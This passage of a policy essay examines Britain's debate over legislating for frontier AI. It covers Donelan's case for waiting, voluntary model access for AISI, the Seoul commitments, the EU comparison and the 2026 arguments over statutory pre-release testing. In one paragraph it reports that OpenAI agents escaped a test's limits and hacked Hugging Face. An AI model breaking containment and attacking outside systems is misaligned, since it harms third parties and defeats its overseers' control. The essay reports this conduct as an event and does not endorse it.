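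## Her argument that legislation could wait, and what followed

Donelan often cited AISI's testing when MPs asked her why Britain had no law on frontier AI. On 21 February 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow Science Secretary, told the Commons that the government expected, in its own White Paper, that every country would need mandatory reporting on frontier models, and asked why she was waiting. She replied, according to Hansard, that "we have a plan that is working" and that Britain had the world's first institute doing pre-deployment testing. On 17 April Chris Elmore, another Labour MP, accused the government of delaying safeguards for the most advanced models. Donelan called this "absolute tosh" and cited the testing again. Shortly afterwards, Greg Clark asked her whether AISI had had access to the newest models. Her case for waiting therefore depended partly on AISI getting that access.

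Donelan did not oppose an AI law in principle. In December 2023 she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "every nation will eventually have to legislate", though there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. When the Labour MP Nia Griffith asked for a timetable the following April, Donelan said that Griffith was confusing legislation with regulation, which Britain's existing regulators already provided. "We will legislate", she said, according to Hansard, but the government wanted to get the law right. She gave no date in these exchanges and did not say what would persuade her that the time had come, which made her position hard to prove wrong.

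The government's response to its White Paper consultation, published by her department on 6 February 2024, was more specific about when to legislate. Ministers would consider binding measures if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and if they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary safeguards effectively. They would also need to be sure that existing legal powers were insufficient and that new ones would not unduly hold back innovation. In April, Politico reported that three of the four leading developers had withheld access. By the government's test, this counted in favour of legislating, although the report covered only the first few months of a new arrangement.

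### Her reasons for waiting

Donelan's main reason for waiting was that the government had to understand the technology before it could legislate properly. She told the committee that no country had "a full handle on exactly what the risks are". Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member, agreed, saying that people kept telling him to legislate but could not tell him what the law should contain. This was a reasonable worry about a general AI law in 2023, when detailed duties might easily have targeted the wrong dangers.

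The White Paper had proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply, and had said the government expected to give those regulators a legal duty to have regard to them. Clark suggested a one-clause bill to create that duty and asked how it would stifle innovation. Donelan answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just one aspect of AI, and that a bill would surely tackle other issues too. Clark pointed out that the government had said this aspect would need a law.

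His clause concerned regulators such as Ofcom, so it would not have given AISI access to anything. But his reasoning applies at least as well to a short bill on access. Parliament can require developers to let somebody test their models before it knows what those models can do. If anything, the government needs that access more when it knows less about the risks.

Her argument about speed was better. She told the committee that a law takes about a year in Britain and that the next models were due within six months. She was right that a bill introduced that December would have come too late for Claude 3. But the next models are always a few months away, so by this reasoning there would never be a good time to start. The argument was a reason to make a quick agreement with the companies, but the government could have begun a bill as well. By her estimate, that bill would have become law around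 the end of 2024, before Google's late handover of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The July 2024 election would probably have interrupted it, but nobody knew the election date when she gave her evidence.

She also thought that an early law would soon become outdated and deter companies. She told Elmore that the government would not produce "out-of-date legislation as a gimmick", and told the committee that some EU member states feared the EU's AI Act would stifle innovation. Kyle's examples give her some support. He said the United States and the EU had already introduced mandatory reporting, but the American rule came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU had not formally adopted its Act when Kyle spoke, and its duties on general-purpose models did not start until August 2025.

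Labour's proposal for Britain was less vulnerable to this objection. Earlier that February, Kyle had told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary agreement with a statutory code requiring companies to share their test results with the government. Companies would also have to say when they planned to build models above a certain level of capability, and to test them with independent oversight. That level is difficult to set, and a fixed threshold could well go out of date. A duty to share results is more durable because it does not depend on which tests or dangers matter in a given year. It would also burden few firms, since only a few companies build such models and most of them had publicly supported testing at Bletchley. The weakness of the plan was that AISI would still have needed its own access to a model to look for anything the company's tests had missed.

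Donelan also did not think AI needed its own regulator, because organisations use AI in every sector and a new body would duplicate the work of existing ones. Sarah Munby, her department's most senior official, told the committee that regulators mostly had the legal powers they needed and that the remaining work was largely guidance. In its final report in May 2024, Clark's committee said the next government should be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) later called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and urged immediate action. Its examples, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, concern AI systems already in use. No existing regulator had the job of testing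 unreleased frontier models, so Munby's assurance about regulators' powers did not address the problem of getting access to them.

### What voluntary agreements delivered

Instead of a law, Donelan wanted to get promises from companies quickly, as she had at Bletchley. She got more at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

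The signatories included Zhipu AI of China and firms from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Britain could not have used legislation to get such a promise from all of them within six months of Bletchley, so this is good evidence for her view that agreements are faster and reach further than laws.

But each company set its own thresholds, and no government could enforce them. The commitments also did little to improve AISI's access. They asked companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", by evaluators such as independent testers or their home governments, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meant the US government. The reference to home governments was close to the argument Nick Clegg had made for Meta a month earlier.

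In an interview in Seoul, Donelan said the summits would also help Britain write its eventual law. Landi (2024), in *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*, quotes her as saying "we have to know exactly what is going into that legislation". She said that a law must not be out of date by the time the government publishes it, and that the summits helped governments get a grip on the risks. On this account, the voluntary period served to gather the knowledge that a good law needed. That made waiting more defensible, provided somebody eventually used the knowledge to write one.

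Critics of voluntary access also argue that it will fail when it is most needed. A company with time to spare loses little by letting AISI test a model. It has much more reason to refuse when a rival is about to launch, or when it expects an embarrassing result. The record since 2024 supports only part of this argument. Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro late, but AISI received early versions of some of the most dangerous models, including Anthropic's Mythos preview. No company is publicly known to have withheld a model because it feared what AISI would find, though outsiders would struggle to recognise such a case because the company could give a different reason or none.

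### The comparison with the EU

Donelan told the committee in December 2023 that the EU's AI Office was two to three years from being fully functional, and that "this whole thing will have moved on dramatically by that point". Her estimate of the timing was accurate. The European Commission, of which the AI Office is part, gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a little over two and a half years later. It can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

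By then, AISI had been testing models for more than two years. Britain would have learned much less about them if Donelan had waited for a law before hiring testers, and the comparison with the EU shows she was right to build the institute first.

The EU's slowness does not justify putting off legislation in Britain. The EU was slow partly because its Act covers everything from recruitment software to medical devices, and because the Commission, the European Parliament and 27 member states had been working on it since 2021, whereas Clark was asking about a single clause. In 2023 Donelan could fairly say that Britain had an institute at work while the EU was still negotiating. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, while AISI can only request it.

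It is still unclear how much the EU has gained, because its powers are only four months old. They are mainly for checking whether companies are obeying the Act, and they do not require a company to submit each new model for government testing before launch. The power to demand a model is also of limited use without people who know how to test it. AISI has spent three years recruiting such people, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical staff to government for less than they could earn elsewhere.

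### Labour's promise of a binding law

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Kyle took over Donelan's job. In the King's Speech that month, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not announce a bill. In November Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary agreements binding.

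The bill was then delayed repeatedly. In early 2025 ministers held it back, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In opposition Kyle had proposed a fairly narrow bill, but by June he was planning a broader one for the next session of Parliament. The broader bill, which would also deal with copyright, was harder to agree on. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that the plans had lapsed.

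By then MPs had new reasons to ask for a law. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, Clark's successor as chair of the science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about the hack on 4 September, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson as saying later that month that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", which was consistent with Donelan's position in 2023.

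Ministers had still not settled what a law should do. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Metcalfe had asked much the same question almost three years earlier.

The government made one move towards compulsion that autumn. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in mid-October, soon after the White House reportedly dropped its request that companies hold models back from AISI. Smith wrote that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies worldwide and test their platforms. If that is right, it comes close to a statutory power of access. But Parliament has not yet passed the Bill, and a power to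 inspect companies is weaker than a requirement to submit every new model before release. When Downing Street described the Bill at the end of November, it mentioned essential services, data centres and IT providers, but no powers over AI developers.

### The committee report and the prime minister's statement

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest parliamentary case against relying on goodwill. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members and a Labour chair, Liam Byrne. It praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. It said that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will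 act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

A power of access would not solve that last problem, and the MPs treated the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment as a separate gap. They also wrote that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risks are acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, companies decided this for themselves. Donelan had argued for waiting because laws could go out of date. The committee accepted that regulation would have to become more flexible to keep up with the technology, but saw this as a reason to design the rules differently rather than delay them.

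Byrne put the matter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. Burnham read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Byrne (2026) gives a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

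After three years of research, the government's own experts were still unsure of the risks. Donelan had been right that understanding them would take time. But if Parliament waits until the risks are well understood, it may never legislate, and AISI was now warning that oversight could fall further behind.

Burnham proposed four principles, or "guardrails", which he hoped other countries would adopt:

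- people should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong
- developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts should be able to check how developers are managing the risks
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the companies, which would give them much deeper access than AISI has usually had. Yet the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes him as asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation. He did not propose to require either. Byrne asked whether the companies would follow the principles, and mentioned that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's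 report. Burnham replied that people in the companies had told him that intervention was needed. Their support is welcome, but Donelan had also relied on the companies' good faith.

Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The government would put this international agreement ahead of a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

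### The case for staying voluntary

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, adds that officials feared a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American tools. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, so Reynolds was rejecting compulsion while official support for the testing itself was strong.

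Donelan said that Britain should legislate later, when it knew more. Reynolds's objection concerns Britain's bargaining power instead, so learning more does not weaken it. If he is right, Britain may never be able to pass the law Donelan promised unless other countries act with it.

There are good reasons for this view. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself acknowledged. Companies sometimes withhold products from places whose rules they dislike. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable, though its main concern was data protection. Companies such as OpenAI have also given AISI deeper access than a law might have obtained,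 and a company that resented a new law could offer only the legal minimum.

Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based. Governments commonly treat imported goods this way. A foreign carmaker, for example, has to meet British standards to sell cars there. Whether this would work for AI depends on how much a developer values the British market compared with the trouble of an extra test. Reynolds offered no evidence that any company had threatened to leave. If the law required only the early access that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already give AISI most of the time, leaving would be a surprisingly drastic response.

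A law based on British sales would have less power over a company that did not yet want to sell in Britain. ChatGPT has many British users, so the law could require OpenAI to submit the next version for testing. But Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the law would not have obliged it to give the model to AISI.
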